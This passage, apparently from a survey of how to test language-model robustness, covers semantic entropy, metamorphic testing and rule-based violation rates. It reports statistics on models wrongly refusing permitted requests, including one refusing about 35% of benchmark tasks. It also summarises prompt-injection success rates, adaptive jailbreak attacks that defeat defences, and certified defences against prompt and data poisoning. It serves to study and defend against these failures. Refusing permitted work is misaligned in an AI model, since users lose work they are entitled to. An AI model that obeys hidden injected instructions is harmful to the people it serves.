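A correlation of 0.7 is compatible with the failures on negation because ten answers to the same prompt mostly differ in details such as a name or an added fact, and seldom by a single "not". A scorer can therefore rank most pairs sensibly and still miss the changes that matter most to a robustness tester.

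A scorer that is too strict raises false alarms, while one that is too lenient misses changes in meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested whether simplified legal sentences kept their legal meaning. BERTScore had one of the better correlations with human ratings, but it was higher than the human rating for 82% of the pairs. This may be partly because BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which a tester could correct for by raising the threshold. No threshold would help with the MedMeta conclusions, because the scores hardly differed.

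### Two-way entailment and meaning classes

Entailment gives a stricter test. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. A classifier takes both answers, each joined to the question, and labels the relation in each direction as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The question is included because a short answer such as "Paris" is a claim only when it replies to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

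In principle, this handles cases that similarity scores get wrong. "You can return it" and "You cannot return it" contradict each other. "Yes, within 30 days and with the receipt" entails "Yes, with the receipt", but not the other way round, so leaving out the time limit breaks the equivalence. But the result depends on the classifier's accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their classifier was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on CoQA, both of which have short answers.

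The next step is to sort sampled answers into meaning classes, groups of outputs that the test treats as saying the same thing:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put the first answer in a class of its own.
3. Compare each new answer with one member of every existing class. If the two entail each other, add the answer to that class. Otherwise, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each class.

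If $c$ is a class, then its probability is $p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these class probabilities:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, because most of the uncertainty was about wording.

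Many commercial models do not reveal probabilities. For these, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimate the probability of each meaning class from its share of the sampled answers. They also found that grouping answers by meaning helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while entropy over the exact wording scored 0.69.

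### From classes to a robustness score

Semantic entropy measures how varied the answers to one input are. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrased questions as an extension, and the classes make this simple. The tester pools the replies to both wordings, sorts them together so that the classes are shared, and computes the chance that one random reply to each wording falls in the same class:

$$A(x, x') = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(c \mid x')$$

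This is a form of pairwise agreement. Wu and colleagues compute a graded version for a single prompt by averaging the similarity between all pairs of answers to that prompt.

In the kettle example, the three kinds of reply can serve as meaning classes. The middle column below keeps all three separate, and the last column merges the two acceptable kinds.

| Replies compared | Three classes | Acceptable replies merged |
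|---|---|---|
| Original with original | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Original with paraphrase A | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Original with paraphrase B | 0.56 | 0.89 |

With three classes, agreement falls more than twice as much under paraphrase B as under paraphrase A, yet only A produced more wrong answers. The score penalises the harmless shift more than the harmful one because it measures how much probability moves between classes, not whether the new class is any worse.

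Merging the acceptable replies into one class gives the right verdict, since B then agrees with the original as well as the original agrees with itself. But to merge them, the tester has to know which replies are acceptable, so the classes serve as an answer key and the test no longer works without one.

Entailment is not a sufficient test either. The question "Do you have the receipt?" is neither true nor false, so strictly it entails nothing. A classifier will still output a label for it, but that label is weak evidence of whether asking was a good way to help the customer.

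The row for the original wording also shows why a fixed pass mark would mislead. If a chatbot gave ten equally likely kinds of acceptable reply under every wording, the agreement would be only 0.10, even though the wording had no effect. Comparing the agreement between wordings with the agreement within each wording removes this problem, but the result is a distance between two output distributions, which is a separate proposal.

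### Long answers and open-ended tasks

Longer replies make every method less reliable. A review, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), finds that semantic similarity scores do well on simple texts but fall short on complex ones, where they may be no better than word overlap. Two-way entailment becomes too strict. Two good biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, because each will include some fact that the other leaves out.

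Farquhar and colleagues therefore break a biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answers them afresh. The method then compares these short answers with one another. In a test on 150 claims about 21 people, it detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether a claim was true. Most of the method's errors came from poorly aimed questions.

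Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, also look inside the answer. They argue that a reply can remain similar overall while one name, number or conclusion changes. If nine of ten segments stay the same and one drifts by 0.5, the average drift is only 0.05. Their method splits each output at punctuation marks, represents every segment as a vector and finds the cheapest way to match the segments of the two outputs, where the cost of a match is 1 minus the cosine. If the segments drift by $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $\bar{d}$ is their average drift, the penalty is

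$$L = \bar{d} + \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_n}\right)}{\beta}$$

The logarithmic term approaches the largest single drift as β grows, so one badly changed segment can no longer hide behind the rest.

Li and colleagues use this penalty only to train summarisation models. They compare the results with those of R3F and SMART, two existing methods for training robust models. The table shows how much the summaries changed when the articles were perturbed, measured as 1 minus the BERTScore between the summaries of the clean and perturbed articles. Lower values are better.

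| Model and dataset | Segment penalty | R3F | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.196 | 0.624 | 0.182 |
| BART-base, XSum news | 0.214 | 0.432 | 0.222 |
| T5-base, PubMed | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.609 |
| Mistral 7B, PubMed | 0.553 | 0.519 | 0.488 |

The segment penalty did best in two settings, narrowly in one of them, and worst on the largest model. The T5 result is also less clear than it looks, because under typos only about 8% of the words in the summaries changed, but their overlap with the reference summaries fell by 32%. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rewording may explain part of this fall, but that is hard to reconcile with so few changed words.

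A bigger weakness is that the evaluation relied on whole-output scores, which the study itself criticises, and included no human ratings. The argument for looking at segments is sound, but the experiment does not show that segment scores find the errors people would notice.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, describe a robust open-ended response as one that preserves key information and stays aligned with the original task. Their test instead uses a program to check whether the output follows an altered instruction. They take prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that can be checked this way, and change "no commas" to "no semicolons", for example, or a request for two responses to a request for four. Performance fell by an average of 2.85% across models with up to 14 billion parameters, and by about 4% in the Llama family.

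The altered instruction asks for a different output, and nobody compared the meanings of the replies, so these figures do not show whether meaning stayed the same. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the new rules are harder. In one published example, the altered prompt asks for a reply "in all lowercase letters" and then forbids lowercase letters, so no reply in English could satisfy it.

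### Which differences count

Whether two answers mean the same depends on what the reader needs them for. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the launch of a television service answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. Their method put these answers in different classes and reported high uncertainty, though the difference probably did not matter to the person asking. It would matter to a lawyer calculating a deadline. Farquhar and colleagues accept that grouping answers requires context and judgment, so a tester can't use the same scorer for every application.

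Meaning classes also require equivalence to be transitive, so if $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, then $a$ must match $c$. Similarity above a threshold does not guarantee this. If both of those pairs have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between $a$ and $c$ can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1, or 0.62. The same answers can then produce different classes, and different robustness scores, depending on the order in which the procedure sorts them. If $b$ comes first, $a$ and $c$ both join its class, but if $a$ comes first, $b$ joins it and $c$ starts a new class.

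Strict two-way entailment is transitive, but a classifier's judgments of it may not be, because the classifier makes mistakes. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues also used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule is not transitive, since "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other.

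The best-known objection is that a consistently wrong model passes. The objection also applies to the local definition and to entropy. A chatbot that refused every return would have a perfect agreement score of 1. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

Supporters reply that they never meant consistency to be the only requirement. Wu and colleagues treat it as a property separate from accuracy, and Chatterjee and colleagues present their index of prompt sensitivity as an addition to performance measures. Inconsistency is also a useful warning when nobody knows the right answer. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and found an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model answered wrongly and 1.9 when it answered correctly.

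That reply works for the chatbot that always refuses, since it would fail an accuracy requirement, but it does not help with paraphrase B. A tester who requires both accuracy and consistency will still fail B for asking about the receipt, because adding the accuracy requirement doesn't remove the false alarm from the consistency requirement. To avoid the false alarm, the shop has to specify which changes between the chatbot's replies it will allow.

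## Robustness as expected relations between outputs

The shop can specify those changes with a rule about pairs of replies. The rule might let the chatbot state the receipt rule in answer to one wording and ask for the receipt in answer to another, as long as one reply never says "yes" where the other says "no". Under this rule, two random replies to the original kettle question conflict about 11% of the time. A reply to the original conflicts with a reply to paraphrase A 18% of the time and with a reply to paraphrase B 9% of the time. Only the harmful paraphrase, A, now has a conflict rate above that of the original question. The tester can apply the rule without knowing whether the kettle qualifies for a refund.

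Such a rule is a metamorphic relation, of the kind that software testers already use when they have no full oracle.

### Origins and definition

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route from $x$ to $y$ in a large network. If every link works in both directions, the distance from $y$ to $x$ must be the same. If the route passes through a point $v$, the shortest distances from $x$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $y$ must add up to the total. A program that breaks either rule has a bug, even if nobody knows the true distance.

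Chen and his co-authors also thought testers were wasting the tests a program passed. In another of their examples, a faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 in a sorted list. The tester uses that success to choose the next inputs, the neighbouring entries 18 and 40, and the program fails to find either.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation over two or more inputs as an implication:

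$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)), \qquad n \ge 2$$

A test fails when the input relation $R_i$ holds but the output relation $R_o$ does not. The local definition of robustness is a special case, with $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ as the input relation and equality as the output relation. Using sameness of meaning for both relations gives the test for unchanged meaning, except that the test for unchanged meaning also has an allowance δ for mismatches.

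*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey that Chen co-wrote with Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, defines a relation more broadly, as a set $R \subset X^n \times Y^n$ of permitted combinations of inputs and outputs. This definition also covers tests in which the next input depends on an earlier output, as when the tester takes $v$ from the route the program returned.

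### One test, step by step

Cho and his co-authors built a testing tool and describe it in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). One of their tests of GPT-4o went as follows:

1. **Source input.** A short passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question asks what geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer.
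2. **Transformation.** The tool adds random spaces to the text.
3. **Follow-up input.** The model receives the spaced-out text with the same prompt.
4. **Output relation.** The two answers should be the same.
5. **Verdict.** The model answered "unknown" the first time and "cirque" the second time, so the test failed.

The tool detected this without an answer key, but the failure alone does not show which answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage does not say so. The model might also have changed its answer without the extra spaces, because a generator can break a relation by chance.

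### Relations other than equality

A tester can also require outputs to differ in a particular way. In the table, $p$ is a probability the model gives, $c$ is its confidence in a claim, and $+$ means adding text to the input.

| Change to the input | Expected relation |
|---|---|
| Negate the statement $A$ | $p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A)$ |
| Add evidence $e$ that supports the claim | $c(x + e) \ge c(x)$ |
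| Delete a paragraph before listing the names in a text | New list $\subseteq$ old list |
| Add a condition to a database question | New rows $\subseteq$ old rows |

The negation rule suits forecasts because it can be checked before anyone knows the right answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests models this way. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. The rule also catches the chatbot that refuses every return, which passes any test that only checks whether its answers stay the same. If it answers "no" to both "Can I return this?" and "Will you refuse to take this back?", it contradicts itself.

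The confidence rule is an example of monotonicity, which means that an output may move in only one direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes its checks as a form of metamorphic testing and identifies earlier monotonicity tests as the most similar work.

The rule about names comes from tests of a program that finds biological terms in text. In *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), when a sentence is added to a paragraph, the program should find at least the terms it found in the two separately. A similar relation may not hold for summaries, because their space is limited. If the tester deletes a paragraph that held the main news, a good summary of the rest may include a detail that the first summary left out. Instead of forbidding new facts, it is safer to require that the new summary contain nothing that only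 the deleted paragraph supported, though checking this requires someone to trace each fact to its source.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made relations of this kind part of routine language testing with CheckList, which has three types of test. One uses simple examples with known answers. The other two are metamorphic and need no labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not raise its sentiment score by more than 0.1, where a higher score is more positive.

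In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment system failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Two other commercial systems failed 0.8% and 5.0% of the negative-phrase tests. A directional test can also require a specific change in the output. If two questions about the population of England are duplicates, a model should stop classifying them as duplicates when the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them.

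### What half a million tests found

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks, most of which require equivalent outputs. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tests used 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities in a text.

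The average failure rate was 18%. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 18% and Hermes 21%. These models are now old, so the differences between relations are more informative than the failure rates.

| Change to the input | Expected output | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10 |
| Change capitalisation | Same | 10 |
| Add spaces | Same | 12 |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17 |
| Add keyboard typos | Same | 21 |
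| Add a negation | Different | 27 |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39 |
| Swap two entities in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80 |
| Join two implications (A implies B, B implies C) | A does not contradict C | 0 |

Parent and child is an example of a one-way relation. If the model names one person as the other's father, swapping the two should change the output to "child". This was the hardest relation in the study, and Cho and colleagues list it among those that had many failures and few false alarms.

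The study gives too little attention to the first row, where the tool submitted the same input twice and the outputs still failed the comparison 10% of the time. Much of the 17% failure rate for paraphrases may therefore have nothing to do with paraphrasing, although the two rates are only roughly comparable because the tests cover the four tasks in different proportions.

Cho and colleagues examined chance differently, by rerunning about 99,000 failed tests nine times each. Counting the original run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That is reasonable for the failures that kept recurring, but the other 38% of the tests failed in five or fewer runs.

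Three of the researchers then inspected more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62% of them genuine and 38% false alarms. The sample contained equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the shares among all failures could differ. In the description of LLMORPH, the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Earlier metamorphic tests of language software also produced false alarms, reaching 57% in one study of translation.

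Faulty transformations were the most common cause of the false alarms. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might answer "son" one time and "successor" the next. Both are correct, but the tool counted them as a conflict.

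Rerunning the tests does not remove all of these errors. Among the false alarms due to a bad transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. A question that no longer makes sense after the transformation will keep getting a different answer from the original question, so a persistent failure can be a sign of a bad test.

The tests also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues used the datasets' labels to check whether the answer to each source input was right. It was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relation failed in only about a quarter of those. In most of the rest, the model presumably made a similar mistake on both inputs. In 11% of the tests, the source answer was right but the relation failed. These cases may include false alarms as well as errors on the follow-up input that could not be detected from the label.

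### What researchers have built since

A tester gives LLMORPH a model, a list of unlabelled inputs, a task prompt and a choice of relations. It reports every pair of outputs and whether the relation held. For free text, it compares outputs using the cosine similarity between their sentence embeddings. By default, it treats two outputs as equivalent above 0.8 and different below 0.4.

The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies published up to April 2026. Seventy test language models or systems built on them, 34 use language models to automate metamorphic testing itself, and some do both. Researchers have extended the method to document retrieval, dialogues, agents and code.

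Code allows some of the cleanest comparisons because the outputs can be run and their results compared. MRSQLGen, one of the tools in the survey, rewrites a question put to a database, has the model write a query for each version, and compares the rows the queries return. The relation may require the rewritten question to return the same rows, a subset or a superset. Queries with completely different text can still pass, so the test doesn't need to score text similarity.

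### Where the oracle problem returns

Someone still has to decide which relations are valid, and the answer can differ between systems. Zheng and colleagues warn that a relation that is too weak misses failures and one that is too strong raises false alarms. Their introductory example changes "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and requires the same sentiment label. This relation works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but it would fail for a system that scores sentiment on a scale. Cho and colleagues note that even changing "great" to "superb" may raise the score in such a system.

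Language models can propose relations, though Zheng and colleagues report that many of the suggestions are plausible but wrong. Automation may therefore replace the shortage of relations with what they call a "validity bottleneck", a shortage of people to check the proposed relations.

The implication applies only when $R_i$ holds, so even a valid relation can't test robustness if a supposed paraphrase changes the question. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) measured how much this can matter for small text classifiers. When they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model changed its classification in 17.6% of cases. The rate fell to 1.7% after they discarded variants that failed automatic checks of meaning and fluency.

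The lower figure may not be the true one. In a sample drawn from all the tasks and methods, people agreed that the label still applied to 94.7% of the variants that the meaning check accepted. But the check also rejected 66 of the 245 variants that people considered label-preserving, so it probably threw out some genuine failures. It can also be too lenient. Chen and Besenk illustrate their method with "It provides a fresh perspective", which becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The variant scores 0.65 for two-way entailment, far above the cutoff of 0.08, though many readers would say it gives a different verdict on the film.

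Manual checks of ordinary perturbations have produced very different results:

- *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific analysis, includes an inspection of 50 paraphrased questions from each of three models. The share that kept the meaning was 96% for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B.
- In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), 91.7% of prompts kept their meaning and key information at a low rate of typos, but only 70.8% did at a high rate.
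- Romanou and colleagues, whose judge rejected only five of 2,400 perturbed questions, report that it agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. They asked whether the information needed to answer had survived, which is an easier condition to meet than keeping the whole meaning.

A tester therefore can't assume that a perturbation is harmless because it worked in another study, since its effect depends on which model writes the paraphrases or how strong the typos are. The tester also can't leave the check entirely to another model. *SPARTA* (2025) found that language model judges often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

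### Measuring the perturbations themselves

*perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM tool, offers 68 perturbations in 11 families, including typos, changes of case, altered layout and paraphrases. A tester applies one at a time, which tests each perturbation separately. Perturbations that do not rely on a language model always produce the same result from the same text, settings and random seed. This addresses a problem for standards, because "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies.

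Tran used a language model judge to decide whether 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts had the same meaning. He also measured how many characters had changed, since a judge could score well by approving texts that were nearly identical. Changes to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks preserved meaning in every case. Word-level changes did so in 74% of cases. The average across all perturbations meant to preserve meaning was 67%, compared with 15% for a control group meant to change the content.

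The gap between 67% and 15% shows that the judge distinguished the groups, but 67% is low for a catalogue of edits described as meaning-preserving. Tran attributes much of the shortfall to the judge and the test texts. For instance, replacing letters with lookalikes can leave a sentence readable to a person while the judge marks its meaning as changed. If so, the judge's score is unreliable for those families. The judge also made at least one error in the other direction, approving a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France" and so almost certainly asks a different question.

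The check used only six source texts, and Tran says it does not provide a validated ranking of the perturbations. For now, it is useful as a procedure that a laboratory could repeat on its own prompts, preferably with people checking some of the judge's decisions.

### Moving the work from outputs to rules

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, accepts much of this criticism. He describes false positives as hard to avoid and says that the similarity score his team used to compare answers "effectively becomes part of the oracle". He argues in defence that human effort no longer grows with the number of tests. A tester writes a relation once and can apply it to any number of inputs, instead of labelling each reply.

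That does save work, but only in producing verdicts. At the average failure rate in the study by Cho and his co-authors, a million tests would produce 180,000 failures. About 68,000 of those (38%) would be false alarms, and someone would have to read the failures to find out which.

Terragni suggests a use that avoids most of this reading. A team starts with five to ten relations suited to its own system, runs them whenever the model or prompt changes, and looks for a rise in the failure rate. If the team reuses the same inputs, a bad paraphrase should affect both rounds similarly. Errors in comparing outputs are less predictable, because a new model that writes longer answers could raise the failure rate without making more mistakes. The team would still need to read a sample before concluding that the new model is worse.

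This makes relations better suited to detecting a change in one system than to certifying that a system is robust. An assessor certifying a chatbot must also consider errors that appear in both replies. If the chatbot promises a refund without a receipt however the question is worded, its replies agree, and the shop can find the error only by checking each reply against the shop's policy.

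## Robustness as rules that stay unbroken

The shop's policy can also define robustness. A written list of rules determines which replies are acceptable, and the generator's replies may vary freely in wording, length and content as long as they follow those rules. A perturbation is a problem only if it makes the generator break the rules too often.

### Absolute and relative limits

Let $V(x, y)$ be 1 if output $y$ breaks a rule as a reply to input $x$, and 0 otherwise. The input matters because "No" is wrong for an unopened kettle and right for an opened one. The probability of a violation is

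$$v(x) = \Pr_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[\,V(x, y) = 1\,]$$

An assessor can limit this probability itself or limit how far it rises. If $N(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations of $x$, the two criteria are

$$\text{absolute: } v(x') \le \tau, \qquad \text{relative: } v(x') - v(x) \le \delta, \qquad \text{for every } x' \in N(x)$$

Suppose the shop's chatbot must never refuse a return that the policy allows. It breaks this rule in 6% of replies to the original question, 15% under paraphrase A and 6% under paraphrase B. With δ at 5 points, A fails and B passes. The chatbot asks for the receipt more often under B, but this doesn't affect the result because the rule allows that reply. An absolute limit of 10% gives the same results for A and B. With a limit of 5%, all three wordings fail, including the original.

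The relative and absolute criteria can give different results. A chatbot that breaks the rules equally often under every wording passes the relative test, just as a consistently bad one passes a test that only requires a maintained score. A rise in the violation rate from 0.1% to 4% also passes if the allowed increase, δ, is 5 percentage points, even though violations have become 40 times as common. The relative criterion helps a developer find out whether the wording caused a problem, but an assessor needs the absolute criterion for rare and serious violations.

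In the kettle example, the rule alone determines whether a reply is acceptable, so the violation rate is 100% minus the pass rate, and the relative test is a limit on the drop in score. Most rules cover much less of what makes a reply acceptable. A tester can check "never ask for a card number" on any reply, even if nobody has written an answer key for the question.

### What the rules leave free

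An assessor deciding whether to approve a chatbot cares more about whether it gives dangerous advice than about whether two safe replies match. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives an example of two replies about cleaning a kitchen. One begins "You should clean the surface" and recommends bleach and water. The other begins "To sanitize the counter-top" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. The ammonia makes the second reply dangerous, regardless of the change in first word from "You" to "To".

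An output has *stability* if none of its tokens can change, and *validity* if it cannot change into one of a predefined set of harmful outputs. Stability suits text in which every detail matters, such as the quantities in a laboratory procedure. For most other text, validity is closer to what people want.

A rule that a model must refuse harmful requests still lets it refuse in different ways. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models turn down harmful requests, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. A model that explains its refusal in one run and refuses curtly in the next follows the rule both times, though a strict test for unchanged meaning would count the two responses as different.

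### Why the rules must run in both directions

A model that refuses everything never breaks a prohibition. The kettle rule avoids this problem because it forbids wrongful refusals, but most safety rules say what a model must not do. An assessor therefore also needs rules that require the model to help with legitimate requests, and has to measure the violation rates for the two kinds of rule on different sets of requests.

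The *System Card* (2026) from the AI developer Anthropic for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures both. Anthropic tested the models on clearly harmful requests and on benign requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the table, a harmful response is one that gave some help with the requested harm. "API" means direct access without added instructions. On the claude.ai website, the models also receive standing instructions from Anthropic, called a system prompt.

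| Model | Harmful responses, API (%) | Harmful responses, claude.ai (%) | Wrongful refusals, API (%) | Wrongful refusals, claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Every model gave fewer harmful responses on the website and more wrongful refusals. For Fable 5.1, harmful responses fell by 4.86 percentage points and wrongful refusals rose by 0.34. The overall effect depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 1,000 out of 100,000 sensitive requests were harmful, the change would prevent about 49 harmful responses and add about 337 wrongful refusals, and someone would still have to judge whether that was worthwhile.

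A newer model can refuse more forbidden requests and also help with more permitted ones. Anthropic (2026) tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 61 forbidden requests related to hacking and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, compared with 66.6% and 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. In a similar comparison, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

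The rates in the table describe the models without the extra filters in Anthropic's products, and those filters can affect the rates more than the model does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks when outside evaluators ran it on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to another model. These tasks differ from those in Anthropic's test, and some may fall in areas that the filters deliberately block. Even so, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.01% for the model is weak evidence of how often the service wrongly refuses customers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, also warns that such rates depend heavily on the benchmark, the setting and the judge.

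Anthropic's rates also don't compare a request with altered versions of it, so they are evidence about the absolute criterion but not the relative one. The system card's best evidence on perturbations is qualitative. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

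### Average and worst-case risk

A violation rate that looks tiny can still produce violations in regular use. If each answer breaks a rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.001 and $n$ = 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% over the same 1,000 answers would require a violation rate of about 1 in 19,500.

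The calculation assumes that every answer carries the same risk. An average of 0.001 could also come from one request in 1,000 that always produces a violation, while the rest never do. A tester who picked a request at random and repeated it 1,000 times would then have only a 0.1% chance of seeing any violation. But a user who found the bad request could get a violation whenever they wanted.

A system can pass an average criterion and fail a worst-case one. The kettle chatbot's violation rate averages 9% over its three wordings, which is within a limit of 10%, but its worst wording has a rate of 15%. The Haiku 5.5 refusal rate of 84.3% over 610 runs is also an average, so it doesn't show how the model does on its worst requests. The roughly 96 runs without a refusal could come from ten requests that nearly always get through, or be spread over all 61.

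Average results are a suitable measure for ordinary users, who don't choose their wording to cause trouble, but an attacker looks for the weakest point and can try repeatedly. Anthropic tested whether attackers could take over Haiku 5.5 by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as emails and web pages. The chance of success within 15 attempts was 7.1% overall, 0.2% in coding tasks and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The overall figure therefore understates the risk for a company planning to have the model operate a computer.

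A failed search for violations is weak evidence that none exist. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used an automated attack on 50 harmful requests to test four defences that involve no randomness. When the attacker could not see the defence, Llama 3 8B refused at least 98% of the requests with each of the four. When the attacker could search against the complete defended system, it refused none. Three other defences, which randomly alter the request before the model reads it, still produced refusals 64% to 82% of the time. They suspect that the randomness mostly obstructs the search. If so, better attacks would succeed more often, and establishing how well a defence performs in the worst case would require a proof.

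### Proofs about changed requests

Chen and colleagues' proofs cover a safety detector, a model that scores how harmful a request is. Their method, randomised smoothing, randomly alters tokens in many copies of the request, averages the detector's scores over the copies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The simplest version masks each token with probability β. Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens in the request. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all $d$ of them, and the altered request then gives exactly the same copies as the original. In the worst case, the detector misses the harm in every other copy. If the average score was $p$ for the original request, the score for the altered one is therefore at least

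$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, a detector with a nearly perfect average score of 0.999 is guaranteed only a score of at least 0.009 after the attack. To make such small guarantees useful, Chen and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.000046. At that threshold, a detector that answers only yes or no raises the alarm when about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful.

The method needs many samples because the tester can only estimate $p$, and the proof has to use the low end of the estimate. Chen and colleagues drew a million copies of each request and used a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence. If the detector flags every copy, the bound is 0.9999954, and the formula covers up to four replaced tokens. With 10,000 copies, all flagged, the bound is 0.99954, and the formula covers up to three.

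For 50 requests, a million copies each means 50 million detector runs for every combination of model and noise. Using fewer copies would take much less computation and lose only part of the guarantee. In one comparison, cutting the number of copies to 10,000 lowered the average number of covered replacements from 1.64 to 1.39.

The best result with whole tokens was an average of 2.02 replacements, for a detector built on GPT-4o and a version of the method that swaps in random tokens instead of masks. That is close to the limit for these short requests, since Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that about 2.12 tokens could change, on average, before a request might lose its harmful meaning.

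The guarantee still omits most of what a robustness tester wants to know:

- It covers replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, so an ordinary paraphrase falls outside it.
- It applies to the detector. Whether the generator would have given a harmful answer is a separate question.
- It limits missed harm but not false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but had no independent estimate of how often it would block legitimate requests. Raising it to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero.

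They also describe a version that certifies the generator's outputs, using an oracle that marks each output as safe or unsafe. This would directly bound $v(x')$. They consider it difficult in practice, and the bound would be only as good as the oracle.

### Proofs about changed training data

Ghitu and Wicker prove a guarantee against an attacker who changes the training data rather than the prompt. The defender splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every token. A corrupted training example can affect only the model trained on its part, so $k$ corrupted examples can change at most $k$ votes.

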